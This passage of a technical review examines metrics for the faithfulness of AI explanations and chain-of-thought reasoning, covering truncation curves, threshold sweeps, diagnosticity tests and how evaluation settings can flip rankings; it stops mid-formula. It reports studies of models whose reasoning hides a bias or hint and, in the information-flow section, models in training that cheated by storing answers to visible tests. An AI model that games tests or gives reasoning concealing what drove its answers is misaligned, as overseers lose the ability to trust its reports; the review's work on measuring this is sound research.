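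They plotted how often the shortened reasoning led to the same answer as the full reasoning, and summarised the plot by the area over the curve (AOC). They calculated this area separately for each length of full reasoning, then averaged the areas, weighting each length by its share of the samples. A larger area means that the answer depends more on the reasoning. Suppose the answer matches the final one 40% of the time with no reasoning, 50% with the first quarter, 70% with half, 90% with three quarters and 100% with all of it. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.70 under the curve and 0.30 over it.

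Using the area avoids having to choose a single place to cut off the reasoning, but each point on the curve is still based only on whether the answers match. Lanham and colleagues had the probability of every answer option, so they could also have measured probability shifts too small to change the answer.

Their main model had 175 billion parameters, and they tested it on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Four of the results cover the range:

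| Task | AOC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The area falls as accuracy without reasoning rises, partly for an arithmetic reason. On ARC Easy, the model is right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so it must be right both times in at least 92% of cases, and removing all the reasoning can change its answer in at most 8%. This limit applies to that point on the curve even if the reasoning describes the model's process perfectly. On AQuA, the two accuracies set no such limit.

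Lanham and colleagues don't claim that post-hoc reasoning must be unfaithful. Someone who immediately knows why ice melts could write an accurate explanation afterwards, and covering up the explanation wouldn't change their answer. Siegel and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether an answer causally depends on the reasoning from whether the reasoning reflects how the model decided. Truncation tests only causal dependence, so a low area doesn't establish unfaithfulness in the sense used here.

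### The accuracy confound

To save computation when comparing models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues replaced the area with a single point on the curve, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. They had found that the two measures ranked the tasks similarly. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion, and they concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning.

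Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, 2024) repeated this test on three families of open models. They found a similar pattern under some conditions, but noticed that weak models often favour one letter, such as A, whatever the question. Such a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning because it isn't using the question properly.

They therefore divided the rate by another one, which measures how often the model picks the same letter after the evaluator shuffles the answer options:

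$$\text{normalised unfaithfulness} = \frac{\text{share of same answers with and without reasoning}}{\text{share of same letters after shuffling}}$$

Across models and tasks, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variance in the original measure but 74% in the normalised one. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure is too simple to capture the faithfulness of reasoning.

The normalisation probably creates some of that correlation. Consider three extreme models on questions with four options:

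| Model | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |

A model that is always right picks the correct option wherever it moves, so its chosen letter stays the same only a quarter of the time. Its accuracy therefore makes the denominator small, which raises its unfaithfulness score. For this reason, an $R^2$ of 0.74 doesn't prove that the original measure was only measuring accuracy. The ceiling on ARC Easy supports the concern more directly, because it follows from the accuracies alone, without the normalisation.

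The original measure is also flawed, because it gives its worst score to both the model that always picks A and the one that is always right, and rates the random guesser as the most faithful. None of the numbers in the table depends on the content of the reasoning.

Researchers still use the area but don't always define it the same way. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) credits its AOC scores to Lanham and colleagues but measures accuracy after every 20% of the reasoning, whereas the original measures agreement with the model's own final answer. The difference matters when, for example, a model gives the same wrong answer at every point. Under the original definition, agreement is perfect and the area is zero. Under the accuracy version, those answers would count as evidence that the model needs its reasoning, unless the evaluator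 excludes or corrects for such questions.

### Sweeping the thresholds behind a rate

Some rates depend on thresholds that the evaluator can vary after running the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, all since superseded, pairs of questions such as whether a river lies south of a place and whether that place lies south of the river. Only one of the two answers can be yes. If a model repeatedly answers no to both and gives a plausible argument each time, its stated reasoning probably did not determine the answers.

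They collected ten answers to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, leaned towards yes or no by at least five percentage points.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that bias.

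The first condition requires at least 15 of the 20 answers to a pair to be the same, and moving the threshold by ten points changes that number by one. In one more heavily sampled example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no 99% of the time to one question and 63% of the time to its reverse. The correct answers were no and yes, so its accuracies were 99% and 37%. This 62-point difference would meet the condition at a threshold of 60 but not at 70.

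Arcuschin and colleagues recounted the unfaithful pairs with 20 combinations of thresholds, using five for the accuracy difference and four for the bias. The ranking of models was the same every time. Each model's rate varied by a few percentage points within the range of thresholds they consider most reasonable (40 to 60 points for the accuracy difference and three to seven for the bias). At the published thresholds, GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of 4,834 pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%.

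This is good evidence that the choice of thresholds didn't produce the ranking, but weaker evidence for any particular rate. Other checks mostly moved the rates less than changing the thresholds did. For example, using a stronger model to label the answers changed the rates of the three models tested by at most 0.1 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% when the researchers varied the randomness of its sampling.

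A threshold sweep also reuses the same answers, so it can't show how many pairs met the threshold by chance. For the eight models with the lowest rates, Arcuschin and colleagues collected many more answers per question, and on average 76% of the unfaithful pairs still qualified. About a quarter no longer did, either because they had been close to the threshold or because the original answers were an unusual sample. This check doesn't measure how many pairs that initially missed the threshold would have qualified with more answers.

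Sweeping the threshold also cannot show why the model answered as it did. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a question may change which facts the model recalls, in which case its reasoning would be inconsistent without hiding a bias. They found signs of the bias inside one or more models before the reasoning began, which favours their interpretation that the reasoning does hide one.

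### A cutoff where the scores cluster

Moving the cutoff had a much larger effect on SpatialChain, where GLM-4.1-9B's shortcut rate jumped when the cutoff rose from 0.4 to 0.5. Sousa and colleagues define the shortcut rate as the share of correct answers with low-scoring reasoning. Their instructions to the judge define only three points on the scale (0, 0.5 and 1), which helps explain why its scores cluster.

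The clustering suggests that most of the scores between 0.4 and 0.5 are exactly 0.5. If so, changing the rule from "at or below 0.5" to "below 0.5" would remove nearly all of GLM's shortcuts. The instructions also describe reasoning scored 0.5 as "mostly grounded", with weak or missing support in some step, which is a mild fault for a verdict of unfaithful.

Sousa and colleagues defend the inclusive rule with examples. Many of the correct answers that score 0.5 come with reasoning that only restates the question and asserts the answer. Human annotators gave one such text an average score of 0.30. There were 14 such texts in a sample of 198. These examples support counting texts of this kind as failures, but they don't show that most texts scoring 0.5 are failures.

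The rates barely change between cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.6 because the judge almost never gives a score between those values. This flat stretch therefore also doesn't show which side of the cutoff a score of 0.5 belongs on.

Moving the cutoff outside the flat stretch, or changing the judge, also affects the comparison between systems. The last column gives the judge's average score across both correct and wrong answers. This score needs no cutoff, and higher is better.

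| System | Shortcut rate at 0.5 | Shortcut rate at 0.7 | Shortcut rate at 0.5, second judge | Average score, original judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 0.222 | 0.358 | 0.466 | 0.630 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.324 | 0.373 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.260 | 0.427 | 0.588 | 0.571 |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 0.453 | 0.627 | 0.595 | 0.527 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.580 | 0.622 | 0.699 | 0.346 |

Sousa and colleagues write that, at every cutoff from 0.5 up, the fine-tuned models have the lowest rates and the two InternVL models have the highest. This broadly holds, but at 0.7 GPT-5.4 has a lower rate than the fine-tuned 8B model, and GLM has the highest rate of all nine systems.

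The second judge, GPT-5.6, used the same instructions and cutoff but was stricter with every system. The two judges' rankings correlated at 0.88, but the gap between GLM and the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B was 19 percentage points under the first judge and less than one under the second. If judges use the scale differently, a shared cutoff of 0.5 doesn't set the same standard.

Two annotators who scored the same reasoning for faithfulness also disagreed, with rankings that correlated at only 0.44. The judge's scores differed from the annotators' combined score by 0.27 on average. Sousa and colleagues chose many items near 0.5 for this study, so the error may differ on other items. But an error of that size can easily reverse a verdict near the cutoff.

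The average score can show a difference between models that the shortcut rate at a single cutoff misses. At a cutoff of 0.7, GLM and InternVL3.5-4B have nearly the same shortcut rate, but their average scores are 0.527 and 0.346. The sweep shows that at a cutoff of 0.4, InternVL's rate is already 29.6%, so many of its correct answers rest on reasoning that the judge scored poorly, while almost none of GLM's do. A near-zero rate at a low cutoff is useful to someone who cares mainly about severe failures.

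But averaging treats the step from 0.3 to 0.5 as equal to the step from 0.5 to 0.7, which the judge's instructions don't justify. Publishing how many answers received each score would avoid both the cutoff and that assumption, and the table would be short because the judge uses only a few values.

### Comparing rates from different papers

Papers that report a percentage of unfaithful explanations may be counting different things. In each row below, the last column gives one published rate:

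| Source | What counts as unfaithful | Share of what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | at least one inserted word flips the answer and goes unmentioned | all inputs | 23.5% |
| Siegel and colleagues | the explanation omits a word that flipped the answer | insertions that flip the answer | 29.3% |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | reversed questions get inconsistent answers in line with a bias | question pairs | 13.49% |
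| Sousa and colleagues | the judge's score is at most 0.5 | correct answers | 45.3% |

The unfaithfulness rates for GLM-4.1-9B, in the last row, and GPT-4o-mini, in the row above, come from different tests and have different denominators. A system could do well on one test and badly on the other, so the gap between the rates doesn't show that GLM-4.1-9B is more than three times as unfaithful as GPT-4o-mini. Sweeping the cutoff within either paper wouldn't make the rates comparable, because the paper's test, inputs and denominator would stay the same.

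Even the rates in the first two rows, which come from the same dataset and nearly the same test, aren't comparable. They have different denominators, and the search procedures differed. Siegel and colleagues tried up to 80 random words per input and kept only the 20% that a language model scored as most natural, while Atanasova and colleagues tried 16 and report no such filter. They also tested different models, so it's unclear how much of the gap between 23.5% and 29.3% comes from the models and how much from the procedure. Comparing two models by rate requires running both through the same test, with the same insertions or questions, judge and cutoff.

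## Testing whether threshold-free scores recognise faithful explanations

A score that averages over every cutoff can still be higher for the less faithful of two explanations, and the score alone would not reveal the error. To test a metric, researchers need pairs of explanations in which they already know which one is more faithful. They have to construct these pairs because nobody can observe a model's true reasons.

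### Real attributions against random numbers

Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, which measures how often a metric scores the more faithful of two explanations higher:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ scores it as more faithful. To estimate this probability, the researcher collects a set of pairs $Z$ and counts the share that the metric puts in the right order:

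$$D(F) \approx \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z} \mathbb{1}(u \succ_F v)$$

Each pair contained an attribution from a real method, such as LIME or integrated gradients, and a random attribution, with every token's score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Chan and colleagues reason that the random attribution is less faithful because its scores are unrelated to the model's behaviour, which a real method at least uses. They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN).

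| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, averaged over five cutoffs | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency, averaged over five cutoffs | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with probability | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Smallest share of tokens that flips the answer | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
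| Whether removing the top token flips the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The third and fourth metrics need no cutoff, because both correlate attribution values with the model's probabilities as tokens are removed or added. The last two depend on whether the predicted label flips. Chan and colleagues point out that flips also depend on the classifier's bias towards particular labels. If a classifier labels even an empty text positive, deleting words from a positive review may never flip the prediction, however good the explanation is.

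The test assumes that the real attribution is the more faithful one in nearly every pair. Chan and colleagues prove that if each pair's probability of being in the wrong order is less than ε, the estimate is off by less than ε. They expect ε to be small but don't measure it. If ε were 5%, the error could be larger than the gap between comprehensiveness and monotonicity on BERT.

The choice of real methods may also favour some metrics. One of these methods, word omission, scores each token by how far the probability falls when that token is removed, which is almost what comprehensiveness measures. Random numbers are also a weak baseline. A useful metric must distinguish them from a real attribution, but a metric that does so may still misrank two real methods, which are what evaluators usually need to compare.

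### Soft and ordinary erasure

Zhao and Aletras used the same test to compare soft erasure, which masks each token's vector in proportion to its importance, with ordinary scores averaged over five rationale lengths. They tested five attribution methods on film reviews (SST), medical abstracts (Evidence Inference), news articles (AG News) and reading comprehension (MultiRC):

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, soft | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, soft |
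|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.384 | 0.467 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| AG News | 0.416 | 0.649 | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| MultiRC | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.282 | 0.527 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft erasure did better in six of the eight comparisons. The exceptions were comprehensiveness on MultiRC and sufficiency on AG News, although the paper's text swaps the two datasets. The improvement is large but brings the scores only to around 0.5.

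The ordinary scores are surprisingly low. For BERT on SST, comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 41% in this experiment, compared with 75% in Chan and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used partly different attribution methods, which may explain some of the gap. Another possible reason is that Zhao and Aletras count any rise in the model's probability as zero, so two attributions can tie at zero, and the diagnosticity formula gives no credit for a tie. Zhao and Aletras don't report how many ties occurred, so it is unclear how much of the gap ties explain.

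The scale problem that Huang and Chan found in soft erasure also affects this test. Random values between 0 and 1 keep half of the input on average, often far more than real attributions do, so the sufficiency comparison may partly measure how much text each attribution keeps.

Zhao and Aletras also tested the ordinary scores at individual rationale lengths. On SST and AG News, diagnosticity first rose with length and then fell, because a long enough random selection contains much of the text the model relies on. The faithfulness scores generally kept rising. Choosing a length because it gives higher scores can therefore make the evaluation less diagnostic. On MultiRC, the scores were higher at a length of 30% than at 20%, but they were worse at telling real attributions from random ones.

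### Explanations degraded by known amounts

Zheng and colleagues took an explanation from an established method and replaced more and more of it with noise, rather than relying on a single comparison with random numbers. For images, the noise levels were 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. Less noise should mean a more faithful explanation, so they knew how a good metric should rank the six versions.

They measured agreement with that order in two ways. First, they computed each version's area score over removal levels from 5 to 95%, ranked the six versions by that score, and correlated the ranking with the known one. Second, they ranked the versions separately at each of the 19 levels, correlated each ranking with the known one, and averaged the 19 correlations. The table shows results for explanations from GradCAM, a method that highlights regions of an image, when the evaluator removes the important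 features. The signs are reversed from those in the paper, so 1 means the correct order and −1 means exactly backwards.

| Dataset | Metric | Agreement using the area | Average agreement at single levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary removal | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ROAR | −0.63 | −0.54 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary removal | −0.81 | −0.57 |
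| CIFAR-100 | ROAR | −0.99 | −0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The first row is good evidence for averaging over cutoffs. On Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary removal often gave the wrong order at a single level, but the errors largely cancelled out in the area. On CIFAR-100, it tended to give the wrong order at most of the levels, and the area was wrong even more consistently. Averaging therefore helps when the errors differ from level to level, but it can't correct an error that most levels share.

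F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and limits how much of each input the evaluator removes, did best in all of these comparisons. Its area still ranked the CIFAR-100 versions less accurately than its single levels did on average.

The differences almost vanished on the text datasets SST-2 and BoolQ, where ordinary removal and F-Fidelity both recovered the known order nearly perfectly at single levels. Zheng and colleagues recommend ordinary removal, the simpler metric, when a model tolerates missing features well, as many text models do. These results don't address Crothers and colleagues' objection that masking affects some classifiers more than others, because every version in the test explained the same classifier.

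Degrading an explanation tests whether a metric can detect increasingly severe damage, which is harder than scoring the explanation above random numbers once. However, the known order is reliable only if the starting explanation is good, since adding noise to a poor one may not make it worse. The degraded versions also differ only in how much noise they contain, whereas two attribution methods can differ in other ways, such as whether they highlight one large patch or scattered pixels. A metric that detects noise may therefore still misrank the methods.

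### Edited models with known reasons

Random words can't pass for a written explanation in the way that random numbers can pass for an attribution, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited models to give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one model might be edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second, even though it is as fluent as "Rihanna is a lawyer" and supports the same answer.

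They call the resulting measure causal diagnosticity:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(\bar\varepsilon_i,\,\tilde\varepsilon_i)\in Z} \mathbb{1}\big(F_{\bar M}(\bar\varepsilon_i) > F_{\bar M}(\tilde\varepsilon_i)\big)$$

Here $\bar M$ is the edited model under test, $\bar\varepsilon_i$ is the explanation that matches its edit, and $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ is the one that matches the other model. The benchmark has four tasks:

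| Task | How the two models' reasons differ |
|---|---|
| Fact checking | Rihanna is not a singer because she is a researcher, or because she is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Paris goes with France because it is the capital, or only because it is a city there |
| Object counting | Two of three objects are fruits in both models, but not the same two |
| Multi-hop reasoning | One fact in a chain differs, such as whether Genghis Khan had seven children or eleven |

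In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by adding the new facts to the prompt, and prepared explanations that state the edited facts. They tested seven metrics on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Four of these alter a chain of thought: one cuts it short (early answering), one replaces it with dots (filler tokens), one inserts mistakes and one paraphrases it. The original versions record whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava added continuous versions that measure how much the answer's score changes. A larger change means the explanation is rated more faithful, except with paraphrasing, where a smaller change does.

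The table gives the diagnosticity of both versions on Qwen, with the yes-or-no version first:

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.030 / 0.752 | 0.014 / 0.501 | 0.082 / 0.468 | 0.060 / 0.490 |
| Filler tokens | 0.008 / 0.824 | 0.004 / 0.554 | 0.047 / 0.432 | 0.050 / 0.515 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.074 / 0.493 | 0.082 / 0.580 | 0.150 / 0.579 | 0.085 / 0.440 |
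| Paraphrasing | 0.278 / 0.561 | 0.025 / 0.561 | 0.186 / 0.609 | 0.050 / 0.510 |

The continuous version scored higher in all 16 comparisons, and Zaman and Srivastava conclude that continuous metrics are more diagnostic. But five of the 16 continuous scores were below 0.5, and several others were barely above it. Of the seven metrics, only paraphrasing scored above 0.5 on every task with both models, and the difference was statistically significant in only five of those eight tests. On multi-hop reasoning, no metric was significantly above 0.5.

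The best results also didn't carry over to other conditions. On fact checking, the continuous filler-token score fell from 0.824 on Qwen to 0.280 on Gemma. Even on Qwen, it fell to 0.459 when Zaman and Srivastava edited the model's weights instead of its prompt, and to 0.475 when the model wrote its own explanations. Early answering fell from 0.752 to 0.484 and 0.504 under the same two changes.

Zaman and Srivastava report a correlation of 0.91 between the results of the two editing methods across metrics on fact checking. Most of that agreement comes from two yes-or-no metrics that score almost zero under both methods. Without those two, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.37. This may be because weight editing worked less well, but the high correlation doesn't show that the ranking of the continuous metrics is stable.

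The test also depends on whether the edits succeed. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how likely each explanation was under the edited model, expecting the faithful one to be more likely. This held for nearly all pairs in fact checking but for fewer than half in the analogy task. Results on the analogy task are therefore weak evidence about any metric. They include the highest score in the main experiments, 0.939 for CC-SHAP on Gemma. CC-SHAP, which compares the input tokens that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation, scored 0.318 on Qwen.

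Tests on larger models suggest that two metrics can also give opposite results on the same task. On object counting with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the continuous paraphrasing score reached 0.936 and the filler-token score fell to 0.084. One possible reason is that the answer moved less after any change to the faithful explanation than after the same change to the unfaithful one. The paraphrasing test treats small movements as evidence of faithfulness and the filler-token test treats large ones that way, so the same stability would raise the first score and lower the second.

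### Ties between yes-or-no scores

The diagnosticity formula counts a pair as correct only if the faithful explanation scores strictly higher, so a tie has the same effect as a higher score for the unfaithful explanation. Ties are rare with continuous scores but common with yes-or-no scores. For example, if removing the reasoning changes the answer for neither explanation, both get the same score.

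Some invented metrics show how much this matters. The last column counts each tie as half a win, which is the average result of breaking ties at random.

| Metric | Wins | Losses | Ties | Diagnosticity | With ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every explanation the same score | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Says yes or no at random | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Draws a random decimal number | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
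| Says yes to 10% of faithful and 2% of unfaithful explanations | 9.8% | 1.8% | 88.4% | 0.098 | 0.54 |

The first three metrics carry no information, yet their diagnosticity ranges from 0 to 0.50. The fourth carries some, since it is five times as likely to return yes for a faithful explanation as for an unfaithful one, but it scores lower than a random yes-or-no answer. A baseline of 0.5 is therefore appropriate for a metric that never ties but too high for one that often does.

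Zaman and Srivastava don't report ties, so nobody can calculate the corrected scores from their tables. But the possible range is easy to work out. If $W$, $L$ and $T$ are the shares of wins, losses and ties, the corrected score is

$$W + \tfrac{1}{2}T = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + W - L)$$

It is lowest, at $W$, if there are no ties, and highest, at $(1+W)/2$, if there are no losses. For fact checking on Qwen, this gives:

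| Metric | Yes-or-no version, possible range with ties as half | Continuous version, strict wins |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.030 to 0.515 | 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | 0.008 to 0.504 | 0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.074 to 0.537 | 0.493 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.278 to 0.639 | 0.561 |

The continuous versions of early answering and filler tokens would stay ahead however many ties occurred, because their strict wins alone exceed the most the yes-or-no versions could reach. For the other two metrics, ties could change the order. The continuous version is certain to stay ahead in seven of the 16 comparisons. The results of the other nine, including all four on multi-hop reasoning, depend on the unreported number of ties.

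The same calculation supports one of Chan and colleagues' conclusions. They estimate that the metric based on removing the top token treats up to 86% of explanations alike, so ties must account for much of its low score. But even with no losses, it would score only 54% on BERT and 55% on the CNN, less than every other metric they tested scores from strict wins alone.

Ties are a problem even when they receive half credit, because a metric that scores two explanations of the same output equally doesn't help an evaluator choose between them. A continuous score can often separate them. But an evaluator comparing averages over thousands of outputs may not need every pair to differ. The fourth invented metric, for example, would show a clear difference between 10% and 2%. Publishing wins, losses and ties separately would serve both evaluators.

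Ties may also explain why the counterfactual test scored 0.000 on every task with both models. This test checks whether an explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer. The prepared explanations were probably fixed before the insertion, so neither explanation in a pair would mention the new word and both would get the same verdict. If so, the zeros show that the test can't distinguish these pairs, but they are weak evidence of how it performs when a model writes a new explanation after each insertion.

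Of these designs, only editing a model tries to set the true reason for an answer. It also prevents a metric from succeeding merely by rejecting nonsense. When the edits work, this design can show whether a metric recognises the true reason. But adding a fact to the prompt mainly tests reliance on information in the prompt, and a metric may behave differently when the reason comes from what the model learned during training.

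### A continuous measure that ranked two models backwards

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tested metrics on whole models instead of pairs of explanations. Their metrics measure how much of the information behind an answer passes through the chain of thought and how much comes directly from the prompt. None needs a selection or verdict cutoff.

One metric, KL-Nec, blocks the answer from drawing on the reasoning and measures how far the answer probabilities move. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

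$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\;\|\;p(A \mid P)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the chain of thought and $A$ the answer. A larger value should mean the answer depends more on the reasoning. Some other metrics use gradients to compare the answer's sensitivity to the prompt with its sensitivity to the reasoning. Others measure how uncertain a separate model is about the answer after reading only the reasoning.

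To check these metrics, Jia and colleagues added hints to questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's reasoning did so in 89.4% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%. The gradient and uncertainty metrics also ranked Qwen above DeepSeek, but KL-Nec ranked DeepSeek higher, by a statistically significant margin. Statistical significance shows only that the two models' scores differ, not that the metric ranks them correctly.

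Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and unreliable by itself. Another possibility is that KL-Nec and the judges measured different things, since KL-Nec measures whether the answer needs the reasoning, while the judges assessed whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Reasoning that the answer barely needs can still describe accurately what influenced the model, as Lanham and colleagues noted of reasoning written after the conclusion was settled. In either case, KL-Nec can't replace checking whether the reasoning discloses that the model used a hint.

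A related metric, which blocks access to the prompt instead, had a clearer defect because it partly measured the model's confidence. In a model trained to repair code, its value rose and fell with the model's uncertainty about the answer. The gradient version varied much more smoothly, and Jia and colleagues used the gradient metrics as their main measures.

The comparison is better at identifying bad metrics than at confirming good ones. With only two models, a metric unrelated to faithfulness would still have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The models also differ in size and training, and any of these differences could lead a metric to rank them correctly without measuring faithfulness. The standard relies on yes-or-no verdicts by language models, so the test still involves a cutoff even though the metrics don't.

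Jia and colleagues' training experiments add somewhat broader evidence for the gradient metrics. They trained models on code repair with the usual method and with four modified ones. The models often cheated by writing programs that stored the answers to the visible tests. Three of the modified methods made the models' reasoning reveal this cheating much more often and also reduced the gradient measure of direct reliance on the prompt. The fourth, which blocks gradients between the answer and the prompt during training, improved neither. This result makes it less likely that the metric improves simply because the gradients were altered, although the evidence comes from only one kind of cheating.

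## Choices that remain when the cutoff is gone

An area score removes the need to choose a single cutoff, but to draw the curve, the evaluator still has to decide how many features to remove at each step, what to replace them with, and whether to rescale the attributions first. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) tested how far someone could change the outcome of a comparison by adjusting only these settings. They used the area under the curve throughout and kept replacing pixels until none of the original image was left, so their test had no selection cutoff.

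They compared three attribution methods for images. Saliency scores each pixel by the size of its gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and photographs (ImageNet), with 100 to 1,000 from each dataset. Wickstrøm and colleagues chose options that are common in published work:

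| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Pixels replaced per step | 14, 28 or 56 (112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet) |
| Replacement | Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blur |
| Rescaling the attributions first | yes or no |

These combine into 18 settings for each dataset. The base setting was 28 pixels per step (224 for ImageNet), uniform noise and no rescaling.

On MNIST, changing only the replacement produced a different winner. Lower is better:

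| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moved from last place to first. An evaluator who tested only one of these replacements would not have known that the other produced a different ranking.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched the 18 settings for the one that most favoured each method over the other two. On PneumoniaMNIST, they found a winning setting for all three:

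| Method | Base setting | Favouring LRP | Favouring Saliency | Favouring KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 21.31 | 43.53 | 25.86 | 26.42 |
| Saliency | 23.28 | 47.42 | 19.61 | 19.95 |
| KernelSHAP | 22.06 | 45.30 | 19.99 | 19.55 |

LRP comes first in two of these columns and last by a wide margin in the other two, which is good evidence that its rank depends on the settings. The evidence for Saliency and KernelSHAP is weaker, because each beats the other by only about 2% in the setting where it does better, on 500 images, and the paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

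The searches often failed to change the winner. Across the four datasets, they found a setting where a method that lost at the base setting won in three of eight cases. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, Saliency had the lowest area in every published comparison, including those meant to favour its rivals. On MNIST, no setting made KernelSHAP win.

### Scores that grow with the number of steps

In the column favouring LRP, all three scores are about twice as high as at the base setting, although the explanations are the same. This is probably because the evaluator adds up the area without dividing by the number of steps, so more steps give a higher score. The three smaller datasets have images of 784 pixels, so replacing 56, 28 or 14 pixels at a time takes 14, 28 or 56 steps. An output between 0 and 1 can't produce an area above 28 in 28 steps, yet several published scores exceed 40.

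The MNIST scores allow a more exact check. Joining 28 points with straight lines gives a curve 27 units long, while 56 points give 55 units and 14 points give 13. If only the number of steps changed, the scores should be multiplied by 55/27, or 2.04, in the first case and by 13/27, or 0.48, in the second. Two of the searches produced almost exactly these ratios:

| Method | Base setting | Favouring Saliency | Ratio to base | Favouring KernelSHAP | Ratio to base |
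|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 51.41 | 2.04 | 12.07 | 0.48 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 41.57 | 2.05 | 9.72 | 0.48 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 49.25 | 2.06 | 11.53 | 0.48 |

Both searches therefore seem to have kept uniform noise and changed only the step size. Saliency's lead over KernelSHAP rose from 3.71 to 7.68 in one search and fell to 1.81 in the other, but the lead divided by the length of the curve was 0.14 in all three cases. The search favouring LRP on PneumoniaMNIST fits the same pattern, so LRP's win there is probably the base result on a different scale.

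This also affects the results Wickstrøm and colleagues report for single methods. When they looked for the setting that gave LRP its best score on MNIST, the score fell from 25.20 to 7.86. If that setting used 14 steps, the change of units alone would lower the score to about 12.1.

The problem with units doesn't affect reversals within one setting, because all three methods are scored over the same number of steps. The change of winner between noise and blur therefore stands. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) divides the area by the number of features, and doing the same here would prevent the problem.

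Step size can still matter in other ways. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that changing only a few pixels at a time can make a network respond erratically, while large steps give a coarse curve. On MNIST, however, step size appears to have changed little except the units. Rescaling should matter even less, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation keeps the pixels in the same order, and an area score uses only that order. (Ranking the pixels by absolute size after rescaling could change the order.) The 18 settings are therefore nearly equivalent to three tests, one for each replacement.

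### Mean Resilience Rank

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods in every setting and averaging the ranks. If $A$ is the set of settings and $M$ the number of methods, a method's Mean Resilience Rank (MRR) is

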